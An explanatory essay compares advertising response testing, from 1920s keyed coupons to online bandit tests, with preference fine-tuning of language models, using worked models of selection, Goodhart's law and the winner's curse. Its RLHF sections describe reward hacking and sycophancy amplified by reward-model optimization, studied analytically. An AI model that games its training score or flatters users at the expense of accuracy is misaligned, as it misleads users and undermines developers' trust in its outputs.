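# What Optimizing Messages Against Measured Response Has Selected For, from Mail Order to AI Fine-Tuning

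## How do advertisers and AI developers optimize messages against measured response?

Optimizing a message against measured response means writing several versions, showing them to people, counting what those people do, and carrying the most successful version into the next round. Mail-order advertisers worked this way in the early twentieth century. Publishers, online shops and fundraisers now do it with software. Since about 2019, developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have used a related procedure in which they ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind.

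Each version being tested is a *variant*. The *measured response* is the countable reaction used to judge it, such as a returned coupon, a click, a purchase, a donation, or a vote between two answers. This response is nearly always a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to count, such as lasting customers or correct answers. *Selection* occurs when features of winning variants become more common, whether or not anyone intended it. An advertiser can keep the better of two headlines without knowing why it did better.

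It is hard to establish from the outside that testing selected for a tactic. A tactic may be common because it won tests, because firms copied one another, or because it costs nothing to use. A count of advertisements can show that a tactic is common, and test records can show that it won, but showing that testing made it common also requires evidence that the people who adopted it were acting on test results.

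### Coupons and split runs

A keyed advertisement carries a code that identifies where the reader saw it. *The Advertiser's Handbook* (1922) reproduces a coupon marked "KS10" for one magazine and another marked "Cos. Oct." for the October *Cosmopolitan*. When a reader mailed in the coupon, the advertiser used the code to credit the reply to the right magazine. Advertisers with no room for a coupon varied the address instead. They invented department numbers and post-office boxes, or changed the owner's middle initial, so that Felix A. Davis in one magazine was Felix B. Davis in the next. Some replies always arrived without a key, and the handbook advised dividing these among the magazines in proportion to what each usually brought in.

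An advertiser can use a key of this kind to compare magazines, but comparing wording also requires changing the advertisement. Large agencies did this routinely by the 1920s. *Scientific Advertising* (Hopkins, 1923) described keyed comparisons of headlines, pictures, sizes and arguments, with the returns on file for thousands of advertisements in a single line of goods.

Deciding what to count was harder. In *Book on Advertising*, a manual that cites sales figures for 1905, De Weese warned that the magazine that drew the most inquiries often did not bring the most sales, because some readers sent off for free booklets out of habit. Hopkins dealt with this by judging advertisements on cost per customer or per dollar of sale. According to *The History of Copytesting*, the maker of Ipana toothpaste surveyed the people who returned its coupons and found that the great majority of the coupons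 came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used the toothpaste. So the trade knew early on that an advertisement could draw many replies without bringing many new sales, and the usual remedy was to count something closer to money.

Timing can also distort a comparison. If one advertisement runs in January and another in March, the difference in replies may come from the weather. The handbook suggested running the two versions in separate cities of similar size and character, which removes differences in timing but leaves any differences between the cities. The split-run test removes both. *Using Research in Farm Publications*, by the staff of an Iowa farm paper, describes how newspapers ran it. Every other copy off the press carried different wording, so half the readers got each version on the same day, and the advertiser counted coupons. The advertising executive David Ogilvy preferred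 this method to interviews. In *Ogilvy on Advertising*, he explained that the two advertisements make different promises in their headlines and both end by offering a free sample, and the headline that draws more requests wins. He credited the invention to Richard Stanton and said its main limit was that it could test only two headlines at a time.

The farm paper had no coupons to count for its articles, so it sent different versions to different counties and had interviewers ask what people had read. In January 1960 it tested two versions of a report on soil acidity. One was close to the government's press release, and the other used shorter words and opened with a question to the farmer. Among the men interviewed about the harder version, 30 percent had read most of it, compared with 43 percent for the easier one. With about 100 men per version, chance alone would produce a gap that wide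 roughly one time in twenty. Small samples like this were a common weakness of print testing that online testing largely removed.

### Online tests and automatic allocation

In an A/B test, a website randomly assigns each visitor to the existing version (the control) or a changed one (the treatment). *Introduction and Motivation*, a Cambridge University Press chapter on online experiments, states that a returning visitor keeps seeing the same variant and that the site computes its measures from logs of what visitors do. Like the use of alternate copies off the press, random assignment balances everything else between the groups so that, according to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), only the change and random noise can explain a difference.

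The changes tested can be slight. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (2023), an encyclopedia entry, shows two nearly identical advertisements from Microsoft's search engine Bing, one with extra links to pages within the advertiser's site. Those links are worth tens of millions of dollars a year to Bing. Gains of that size make it worthwhile to test almost everything. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, Netflix, Booking.com and Meta together run thousands of experiments a year.

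During an A/B test, half the audience sees the worse variant. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this drawback on Yahoo's front page, where editors wrote a few headlines for each article. The site showed the headlines equally often for the first hour, then showed everyone the one with the highest click-through rate (the share of people shown a message who click on it). Because news ages quickly, the test hour used up about 24 percent of all views. The winners' click-through rates also shifted by 12 percent on average after the test, so the winning headline might not have remained the best.

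Their alternative moves views towards the leading headline while the test is still running. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Yahoo's researchers chose a method called Thompson sampling. For each headline, the system keeps a range of plausible click-through rates, which narrows as views accumulate. Each time a visitor arrives, it draws a random value from each headline's range and displays the headline with the highest value. Suppose two headlines have had 1,000 views each, with 30 clicks for one and 20 for the other. The first would then get about nine in ten of the next views, and the second would get the rest in case its lower count was due to chance. Mao and colleagues found that this method produced 3.69 percent more clicks than the one-hour test in a simulation with real view counts and computer-generated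 clicks.

By 2026 the supply of variants had changed as well. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, describe the advertising system of the game platform Roblox, where a single game may have many advertisements with different images, titles and videos. AI tools have made new versions nearly free, so most versions have hardly been seen by anyone. The system therefore estimates a new advertisement's appeal from the record of its campaign, of the game and of the audience, and gives more weight to the advertisement's own record as views come in. The estimate is

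estimated rate = (κμ + y) / (κ + n)

where n is the number of views, y the number of people who went on to enter the game, μ the rate for the campaign, and κ the number of views at which the two records count equally. With κ at 500 and a campaign rate of 2 percent, an advertisement with 500 views and 20 plays gets an estimate of 3 percent, halfway between the campaign's 2 and its own 4. Thompson sampling then decides which versions go forward to the final choice. On replayed traffic the method raised the predicted rate of play by 8.14 percent, against 2.80 percent for a random shortlist of the same size. Roblox ran an A/B test on live traffic before putting it into production.

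Such a system can run without anyone looking at the winning advertisement. Roblox's software acts on the counts directly, whereas Hopkins's contemporaries read their returns and drew lessons from them.

### Fine-tuning a language model on preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a model at this stage may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers then train the model on written examples of questions with good answers, after which it replies "Paris". But most requests have no single right reply to copy. People can often recognize a better explanation or a more tactful letter without being able to specify one in advance, and preference-based fine-tuning uses this ability. Its best-known form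 is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The raw material is a comparison. A *rater*, a person the developer has asked to judge answers, sees one prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which reads a prompt with an answer and gives the answer a score, r. The scores connect to the raters' choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

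P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.45, or 69 percent. After the rater chooses, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The push equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome, so it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 0.69 if the rater picks B. The push is larger for B because a less expected choice carries more information. If the rater picks A and each score moves by half the push, the scores become 1.355 and 0.245, and the predicted chance of A rises to about 75 percent. In practice, training changes the reward model's internal weights rather than the two scores directly, so the scores of other answers shift too, including answers no rater has read.

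Only the difference between two scores matters, since adding ten points to both doesn't change the prediction. A wide gap in A's favor means that raters reliably choose A, but it doesn't measure how much better A is. An answer that everyone finds only slightly better can score far above the other.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert gives the objective in a form equivalent to this:

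maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y the model's answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the copy's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model more often gives answers that the copy would rarely have given. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Developers include the penalty because without it the model can drift into odd text that happens to score well. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

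The choice of β has a large effect. Suppose the same two answers are the only ones possible, and the starting model gives A 20 percent of the time. The best solution to the objective multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With the original gap of 0.8, a β of 2 raises A's share from 20 to 27 percent, a β of 0.5 raises it to 55 percent, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.9 percent. Under a weak penalty, the model almost always gives an answer that raters prefer only seven times in ten. Yahoo's old procedure similarly showed every later reader the headline that was ahead after an hour, even if its lead was slight.

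Early fine-tuning datasets were small by current standards. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose method it later followed for ChatGPT, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage.

### The two loops compared

The resemblance extends to the mathematics. In standard RLHF, one prompt leads to one complete answer and one score. Lambert notes that specialists sometimes call this a bandit problem, the same name Yahoo's researchers used for choosing headlines. But Yahoo's editors wrote a few headlines for each article, whereas a language model can write a practically unlimited number of variants itself. An advertiser running a live test also counts real people's replies in every round, while an AI developer gathers human choices in advance and then uses a reward model in place of the raters. Advertising has moved partly in the same direction. Roblox's system also starts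 from a prediction, though it keeps updating that prediction with data from real plays, and Meta has used click data to train a model that writes advertisements.

Besides raters' judgments, developers can use *user feedback*, which consists of reactions from people using the finished product, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Unlike raters, users judge answers to their own questions, without instructions, and only when they feel like it. The table shows the typical case for each group.

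| | Advertising test | Raters | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | A reader or shopper | A person the developer has asked to judge | A person using the product |
| To what | One variant, amid other things competing for attention | Usually two answers to the same prompt | One answer, within a conversation |
| When | Before receiving the goods | Soon after reading, as part of the job | Usually soon after reading, often before relying on the answer |
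| With what knowledge | Knows the need, but not yet the product | Has guidelines and perhaps time to check; may lack expertise or the asker's context | Knows the need, but often not the right answer |
| Who bears the cost of a wrong response | The buyer; also the advertiser, if the reply leads to no sale or the goods come back | Later users of the model, and seldom the rater | The user, and later users if the developer trains on the reaction |

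### The mix of training signals in 2026

AI developers now use human preference as one of several training signals. Lambert, in the edition of November 29, 2026, divides the training that follows text prediction into three methods: imitation of example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last method, a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a piece of code passes its tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

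AI graders fall between human raters and programs that check answers. A grader is a language model that developers instruct to compare answers, or to score one against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example, had a model choose between answers according to written principles. Graders are cheaper than raters and can assess far more answers, but when no program can check an answer, graders also judge it by reading it, as raters do.

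Published recipes show how developers combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, and then some 10,000 prompts with checkable results. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied more on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, running it at large scale on reasoning problems and finishing with a stage that combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Several later developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one final model. The final model writes its own answers and learns from how the relevant specialist would have written them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each drew on more than ten.

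The makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so it is not publicly known how much weight human preference carries in ChatGPT or Claude. Lambert says it is used largely for style, along with preferences that are hard to quantify. The comparison with advertising therefore applies most directly to advice, explanations, summaries and conversation, where a person, or a model standing in for one, reads the answer and judges it by impression.

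## Why can selecting for response produce exaggeration that nobody intended?

A copywriter selling a rub for sore muscles can promise that it helps stiff joints, relieves them, or ends the stiffness overnight, and may sincerely believe all three claims. If the advertiser prints each version, counts the coupons readers send in, and keeps the winner, readers' responses determine which wording survives, regardless of the copywriter's sincerity. If the boldest promise draws the most coupons, the next drafts will start from it.

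### How a feature spreads

Biologists have an exact way to describe this. In 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Price's examples came from genetics, but according to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) the paper offered them as applications of a mathematical treatment of selection in general. The equation applies to anything that leaves unequal numbers of copies, including advertisements. In the simplest form, which *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out, it is

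change in the average of z = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the amount of some feature in each variant, and w is the number of copies the variant leaves in the next round, divided by the average number across variants. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of the product wz minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when variants with more of the feature tend to leave more copies.

Suppose five of the ten liniment advertisements in circulation contain the word "overnight". Those five have a z of 1 and the rest have a z of 0. If each "overnight" advertisement leaves 1.2 copies on average and each of the others leaves 0.8, the average of wz is 0.6, the product of the averages is 0.5, and the covariance is 0.1. The share of advertisements with "overnight" therefore rises from 50 to 60 percent.

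This form assumes faithful copying. The full equation adds a second term, the average of w times the change in z during copying. If an editor strikes "overnight" from one in six of the new copies that contain it, the second term is −0.1 and the share stays at 50 percent. Neither term includes motive, so people's intentions can affect the outcome only through the drafts they write, the edits they make and the versions they agree to keep.

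The covariance doesn't show why a feature spread, either. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out, a trait and success may go together because some third factor causes both. Perhaps the "overnight" advertisements also offered a free sample, and the samples brought in the replies. The word would then spread without having persuaded anyone. So when an exaggerated advertisement beats a plain one, the result is good evidence about exaggeration only if the two were otherwise alike.

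### The best of ten drafts

To see how much exaggeration a single test can add, suppose an advertiser writes ten drafts and keeps the one with the highest response. Each draft contains some amount of useful information, q, and some amount of exaggeration, e. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, so zero stands for a typical draft rather than a perfectly honest one. The two are independent. Response is

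R = q + 0.5e + noise

Readers respond to exaggeration, but only half as strongly as to information. The noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1, represents chance differences in who saw each draft. Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of R is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, and its standard deviation is 1.5.

With bell-shaped distributions, the best of ten drafts averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a response of 2.31. The expected amount of any feature in the winner is 1.54 times the feature's covariance with R, divided by R's standard deviation of 1.5. The covariance is 1 for information and 0.5 for exaggeration, so the winner's expected q is about 1.03 and its expected e about 0.51. The advertiser gets the more informative advertisement it intended, but the advertisement is also more exaggerated. Readers may well be better off with it than with a typical draft,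 so a rise in exaggeration doesn't prove that testing did harm.

The result depends on how readers react. If they notice exaggeration and hold it against the seller, the coefficient on e might be −0.5 instead of 0.5. The winner's expected q is still 1.03, but its expected e is now −0.51, so testing makes the advertising more restrained. Exaggeration can also fail to spread even when readers fall for it. Writers who have a strong fact to report may feel less need to inflate it, making q and e negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the exaggerated drafts' weaker facts lower response as much as their bold promises raise it, so the covariance between exaggeration and response is zero.

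The same rule holds for language models. A developer can have a model write N answers to a prompt and return the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that this changes the average amount of any feature g by exactly

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than the given one. With N at 10, and response in place of the score, the formula gives the same 0.51 for exaggeration in the advertiser's drafts. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. They derive a similar covariance formula for fine-tuning, in which the shift also depends on how varied the answers were to begin with. If a share p of the answers has the feature, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them do and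 about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. A model that almost never flatters gives the procedure little to work on, and so does a copywriter who refuses to write "overnight" at all.

Strong selection can even spread a feature that lowers the average score. Shapira and colleagues show that comparing averages is enough to predict what spreads under weak optimization, but the highest scores matter more as the pressure grows. Suppose every plain advertisement brings in 30 replies, while an exaggerated one has a 90 percent chance of bringing in 10 and a 10 percent chance of bringing in 100, for an average of 19. An advertiser who tests five of each and picks the one with the most replies has a 41 percent chance of picking an exaggerated one. With fifty of each, the chance is over 99 percent. Making variants cheaper to produce, and so easier to test in large numbers, can therefore increase exaggeration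 even when exaggeration usually fails.

### When the facts run out

Repeated testing shifts the balance from information toward exaggeration. A liniment has only so many true selling points, and once the advertisement mentions the best of them, new drafts will differ little in useful information, but they can keep promising more.

Suppose each round of ten drafts starts from the previous winner. The spread of exaggeration stays the same, but the spread of q halves each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on. Suppose a buyer gains one unit of benefit from each unit of information and loses one from each unit of exaggeration. The expected totals are as follows.

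| Round | Information (q) | Exaggeration (e) | Response, without noise | Buyer's benefit (q − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 2.33 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 2.69 | −1.05 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 3.18 | 3.04 | −1.73 |

Response improves in every round, so the advertiser, who is watching the coupons, sees steady success. The buyer does best after the first round and by the third would have been better off with a typical untested draft. The turning point depends on how much harm exaggeration is assumed to do to the buyer. With half as much harm, the buyer's benefit stays level for two rounds, then declines, and turns negative in the fifth. Real exaggeration also has a limit, because a promise can become too extravagant to believe. Beyond that point the coefficient on e turns negative, and testing would keep claims near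 the limit of what readers will accept.

The table shows an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the law to any proxy that becomes a target. Among the first ten drafts, response is a weak but usable guide to the buyer's benefit, with a correlation of 0.24. By the fifth round the correlation is −0.44, because the drafts now differ almost entirely in exaggeration and luck. Readers still respond the same way, but selection has removed the variation that made their response informative.

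Replacing live readers with a prediction of their response adds a further risk. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model predicts past results accurately but gives its highest rating to an action that achieves nothing. The model is accurate for the kinds of action in the historical data, but choosing the action with the best prediction leads to a different kind, for which the model is badly wrong.

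### Lucky winners

Part of any winner's lead is luck. In the example of ten drafts, the winner's measured response is 2.31, of which 1.03 comes from noise. If the advertiser ran the same draft again, the expected response would be 1.28. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *MUSE* (2025) explains, extreme results are more likely to be selected even when chance produced them, so the estimates for the winners tend to be too high.

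The size of the curse depends on the comparison. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates how far the winner's estimate exceeds its own true value from how much the experimenter loses by not picking the truly best option. In the example, the first quantity is 1.03. The second is 0.44, the gap between the winner's expected true response and the 1.72 expected from the truly best of the ten drafts.

Noise slows selection for information and for exaggeration in the same proportion. Doubling the noise's standard deviation cuts the winner's expected q to 0.67 and its expected e to 0.34, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But noise also distorts the lessons people draw from tests. A copywriter who sees "overnight" win by a wide margin may adopt the word permanently and tell colleagues about the margin, even though most of it was chance.

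The error grows when a company adds up its successes. Suppose a website tests 200 changes that have no effect, using the conventional threshold for statistical significance. About five will look significantly better than the control, and their apparent gains will add up to a sizable improvement that doesn't exist. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) notes that repeating experiments on a large scale would solve the problem but costs too much. It proposes a statistical correction that uses evidence from other experiments to moderate each estimate. Mail-order advertisers had no such correction. Writers of advertising manuals are also more likely to print a striking win than a dull one, so the margins they report are probably too large, even where the winner really was better.

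### Which claims can buyers check?

Whether exaggeration raises response depends largely on whether and when buyers can detect it. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before purchase, from experience qualities, which show only in use. *Regulation of Information and Advertising* (Rubin, 2008) gives the color of a suit as an example of a search quality and the cleansing power of a bar of soap as an example of an experience quality. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Rubin's example is an unnecessary television repair, which is hard to detect because the set works when it comes back, as it would have without the repair.

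*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses the common division of goods into search goods, such as clothes, experience goods, such as wine, and credence goods. Most products, though, have qualities of more than one kind. A shopper can see the price of a face cream on the shelf and learn how it feels by using it, but can never find out whether it slowed the aging of their skin, because they can't know how they would have looked without it. A rater who judges a summary without seeing the source text has a similar difficulty.

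Even a price advertisement can include a claim that is hard to check. A shopper who sees "Regularly $50, now $25" can confirm the $25 at the till but may have no way to confirm the $50. Rubin still opposes strict regulation of such advertisements, arguing that they draw attention to price and can push competitors to lower theirs. That argument concerns the market as a whole, and it could hold even if the advertisement with an inflated "regular" price got the best response in every test.

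A seller has little reason to lie about search qualities, because the buyer will see the truth before paying. This argument is weaker when the seller measures success by something that happens before the buyer inspects the product. A false claim about a suit's color may sell no suits, but it can still bring people into the shop, and an advertiser who counts visitors will record a success.

Suspicion is the natural safeguard against exaggeration of credence qualities, which buyers can never check. If buyers discounted every claim they couldn't verify, exaggerating such claims would gain nothing. Ford, Smith and Swasy (1990), in *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims*, ran an experiment with adult consumers to test whether buyers do this. As Nelson had predicted, participants were more skeptical of claims about experience qualities, which they could check only after buying, than of claims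 about search qualities, which they could check beforehand. But they were no more skeptical of credence claims than of experience claims.

### Repeat purchase as a discipline on advertisers

Nelson defended advertising in 1974 by arguing that heavy advertising is a sign of a good product, even if the advertisements contain no facts. A seller can't recover the cost of winning a new customer unless that customer comes back, and customers come back only to products they like. Suppose it takes 50 cents of advertising to win one buyer for a shampoo that earns 20 cents a bottle. If the buyer likes it and buys ten more bottles, the seller makes $2.20 and is $1.70 ahead. If the buyer never returns, the seller loses 30 cents. Nelson added that buyers don't need to work this out. As long as they respond to advertising, the sellers with the most to gain from it will be those with the best products.

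The argument requires that sellers have something to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) showed that the present value of the future profits a seller would forfeit by cheating must exceed the immediate gain. A customer who brings in $2 of profit every year is worth $20 today at an interest rate of 10 percent. A seller who could save $15 by skimping once, before the customer notices and leaves, does better to stay honest, but would gain by cheating if the saving were $30. Fierce competition can weaken the incentive to stay honest, because a seller whose price barely covers costs has almost no future profit to protect. Klein and Leffler therefore found that reliable quality generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive level.

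The economist Richard Schmalensee objected in 1978 that poor products may also be cheaper to make. If cheap ingredients raise the profit on a bad shampoo to 60 cents a bottle, its maker gains 10 cents on every customer, even if none return. The good shampoo still earns more from its advertising, but the maker of the bad one can now afford to advertise too.

Some sellers don't expect to see their customers again. Rubin describes a firm that plans to leave a market and uses up its good name by selling shoddy goods, and may be gone by the time anyone detects the deception. Houses, funerals and many medical treatments bring little repeat business. A US Federal Trade Commission working paper concludes that personal experience works best as a guide to cheap, frequently purchased goods with no hidden health or safety risks. Experience can do little about credence claims, because a customer who wrongly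 believes that a tonic prevented a cold will buy another bottle.

Results from laboratory markets are less reassuring than Nelson's theory. In experiments summarized by the FTC, requiring truthful advertising or labeling was enough to make sellers build a reputation for good quality, but the prospect of repeat sales alone was not. When sellers couldn't acquire a bad reputation, they sold only poor-quality goods.

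Repeat purchases discourage exaggeration only if the test runs long enough to count them. A shampoo maker who counts only first orders will see the gain from an exaggerated promise but miss the customers it drives away. Over two years, the same promise might lose money. Hopkins's rule of judging advertisements by cost per customer, rather than per inquiry, helped by measuring a later step, but people become customers before they have had much chance to be disappointed.

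### Four conditions to look for in the record

This account predicts more than a general drift towards exaggeration. Testing should inflate claims most when four conditions hold together:

1. Buyers find the claims hard to check, so exaggeration continues to raise response.
2. The advertiser measures response early, before buyers have had time to discover the truth and act on it.
3. Other people bear the later costs. If refunds and lost customers fall on another company, or the buyer simply absorbs the loss, whoever picks the winner has little reason to count them.
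4. Selection runs for many rounds, long enough to exhaust the useful facts while promises can still grow.

Where these conditions are absent, tests should often favor plain and specific facts. This account would be doubtful if exaggeration regularly won sales tests for goods that buyers could inspect before paying, or if modest wording kept winning early-response tests for remedies whose effects nobody could judge.

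## What did mail-order testing reward before the internet?

Mail-order firms sold to strangers through print alone, so they could soon tell from their accounts when an advertisement was weak. Hopkins, a copywriter who spent seventeen years at an advertising agency, gave the example of a man selling a five-dollar article. The man's first advertisement brought replies at 85 cents each. A second writer submitted a version he thought better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version brought replies at 41 cents each for two years. At 250,000 replies a year, the third advertisement would cost $102,500 and the first $212,500.

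Hopkins told the story to persuade advertisers to trace their returns, and it works for that purpose. It is less useful for learning what readers responded to, because he didn't name the article or print any of the three advertisements.

### Facts against superlatives

Elsewhere Hopkins was definite about what worked. Mail-order advertising, he wrote, contained no boasting "save of super-service", no entertainment and no wasted space. He thought phrases like "Best in the world" usually did damage, because a reader who noticed the exaggeration would discount everything else in the advertisement. But he thought readers took figures at full value, because they assumed that a specific statement was either true or a lie, and that the better magazines wouldn't print a lie.

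One of Hopkins's examples is a mail-order clothing firm that advertised the "Lowest prices in America" for years, until its rivals all copied the phrase. The firm then promised to undersell any other dealer, and they copied that too. Finally it announced that its net profit was 3 percent, and the next year its business had what Hopkins called a sensational increase. Sellers can easily copy a superlative, and once they all use it, it no longer helps a buyer choose between them.

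This story compares sales before and after a change, and trade might have improved anyway. Hopkins also stood to gain from its lesson, since he was urging businessmen to hire experienced advertising men like himself. He did describe some comparisons that isolated a single change. An incubator seller enlarged a successful advertisement by half to add a row of chickens in silhouette, and the extra space brought no extra sales. But that comparison tested a picture, so it provides little evidence about claims.

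Hopkins's best evidence on claims came from a file of keyed returns on nearly two thousand headlines for one product, all printed above much the same text. He reported that changing the headline often multiplied returns by five or ten. He published none of the figures, but he described which subjects did best. Toothpaste tests had shown that headlines about tooth trouble didn't attract readers, so the most successful maker never used them and wrote about beautiful teeth. In general, he found, people would do much to cure a trouble and little to prevent it. A claim about beauty can be as true as one about decay, but avoiding decay probably matters more to the buyer, and testing removed it from the headline.

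Testers of sales letters used smaller samples. Before mailing five million letters, one magazine publisher might try twenty-five versions on a thousand people each. With samples that small, the winner's curse could be severe. If all twenty-five versions were equally good and averaged 20 orders per thousand, the best would still get about 29 by chance.

### Specific facts that mislead

The facts Hopkins recommended could give a false impression. In his memoir, *My Life in Advertising*, he recounts a campaign for Schlitz beer at a time when every brewer was advertising purity in larger and larger type. He toured the brewery and saw beer cooling in rooms of filtered air, wells 4,000 feet deep, and machinery that cleaned every bottle four times. When he asked why the company didn't tell people this, the brewers replied that their competitors used the same processes, because no one could make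 good beer without them. Hopkins advertised the processes anyway. By his account, Schlitz rose from fifth place to almost level with first in a few months.

These advertisements made *selective claims*, true statements that mislead by leaving out a relevant fact. They didn't mention that other good brewers brewed the same way, so a drinker who switched to Schlitz for its filtered air got nothing that a good rival's beer lacked. Hopkins wrote that he had used this advertising method again and again. He said that few products that dominate a field have any exclusive advantage, and that their makers were simply the first to tell certain convincing facts.

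Precise figures can also be unreliable. Hopkins put the number of experiments behind the brewery's yeast at 1,018 in his 1923 book and at 1,200 in his memoir.

Hopkins had his copy checked for accuracy rather than relying on response to keep it accurate. Chemists checked doubtful claims, and he remarked on how often makers were wrong about things they had asserted for years. On technical subjects, an expert had to approve every advertisement. He took this care partly because good magazines could bar an advertisement for a false claim. So when Hopkins reported that facts beat boasts, he was often comparing drafts that had already passed a check for outright falsehood, and his experience doesn't show what readers would have chosen without that check.

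### A useless medicine that passed its test

Before he advertised beer and toothpaste, Hopkins sold patent medicines, branded remedies that few makers had patented. He later said he no longer approved of such advertising, but he still considered it the hardest test of a copywriter, as severe as mail order, because advertisements had to create the demand for the medicines and sell them at a profit.

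Hopkins's greatest success was Liquozone, a supposed germ killer from Toronto. Its owner had tried four advertising men in four years and was heavily in debt. Hopkins joined in return for a quarter of the company and proposed giving every inquirer a free fifty-cent bottle. He tested the offer in a dozen small Illinois cities. Each request cost the company 18 cents, and within thirty days sales averaged 90 cents per inquirer. Refund claims under a money-back guarantee came to less than 2 percent of sales. The company then made the offer nationwide. Over the next year it received more than 1.5 million requests, again at 18 cents each, with sales of 91 cents per request.

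If those figures are right, a small test predicted the results of a national campaign almost to the penny. But the figures are Hopkins's own, and they are hard to reconcile. At 91 cents per request, 1.5 million requests would produce about $1.4 million in sales, yet he reported a net profit of $1.8 million for the first fiscal year. Repeat purchases after the first month might account for the difference.

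The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams investigated Liquozone for *Collier's Weekly*. *The Great American Fraud* (Adams, 1905) included an analysis showing that it was nearly 99 percent water, with a little sulphuric and sulphurous acid. Adams also reported that a New York laboratory had infected 24 guinea pigs with anthrax and given Liquozone to 12 of them. All 24 were dead within a day. In a diphtheria test, all six treated animals died, while two of the three untreated ones survived. Adams took this as a sign that Liquozone lowered resistance to disease, but with so few animals, both survivors would be in the untreated group one time in twelve by chance alone. The evidence that Liquozone did no good was much stronger. The company's representative attended the tests and accepted that it was useless as an internal germ killer.

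Liquozone had nevertheless passed a test that counted sales, the measure Hopkins trusted more than replies. Trying a free bottle before paying was an unreliable way to check the product because, as Adams pointed out, a large majority of sick people recover whatever they take. Those who recovered while taking Liquozone could easily credit it. A longer sales test would have had the same flaw.

Testing did not necessarily select Liquozone's false claims. Adams wrote that the basic fraud was not Hopkins's doing, and that the company had arranged most of its bogus or distorted medical letters before he arrived. It had already been telling the public that Liquozone was liquid oxygen, which would have frozen a patient's throat, and the business had not prospered. Hopkins tested a new offer, and the old claims spread along with it, as "overnight" could spread with a free sample in the liniment example.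 The memoir describes no test of the free bottle with more modest claims about its contents, so we can't tell whether the false claims helped sales, hurt them or made no difference.

The company's later advertising shows how an exaggeration can survive the removal of every false sentence. In 1905, after heavy criticism, the lawyers on the company's board went through its literature. They struck out mentions of liquid oxygen and of a "great German chemist" named Pauli, who was really a former piano man from Toronto named Powley. Adams thought the new version contained no definite, intentional misstatement. Its advertisements carried the words "I'm well because of Liquozone" in huge type, above a list of diseases "where it applies" that was longer than the old one.

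### Testimonials and follow-up letters

Nearly every medicine firm printed letters from satisfied customers, and a firm didn't need to forge them. Suppose 100,000 people take a worthless tonic and 95,000 of them get better, as they would have without it. If one in a thousand of those who recover writes to thank the firm, it has 95 sincere testimonials. Those who died can't write, and the firm can leave out any complaints. This is also a kind of selection, but it affects which letters the firm receives and prints, before any reader has responded to an advertisement.

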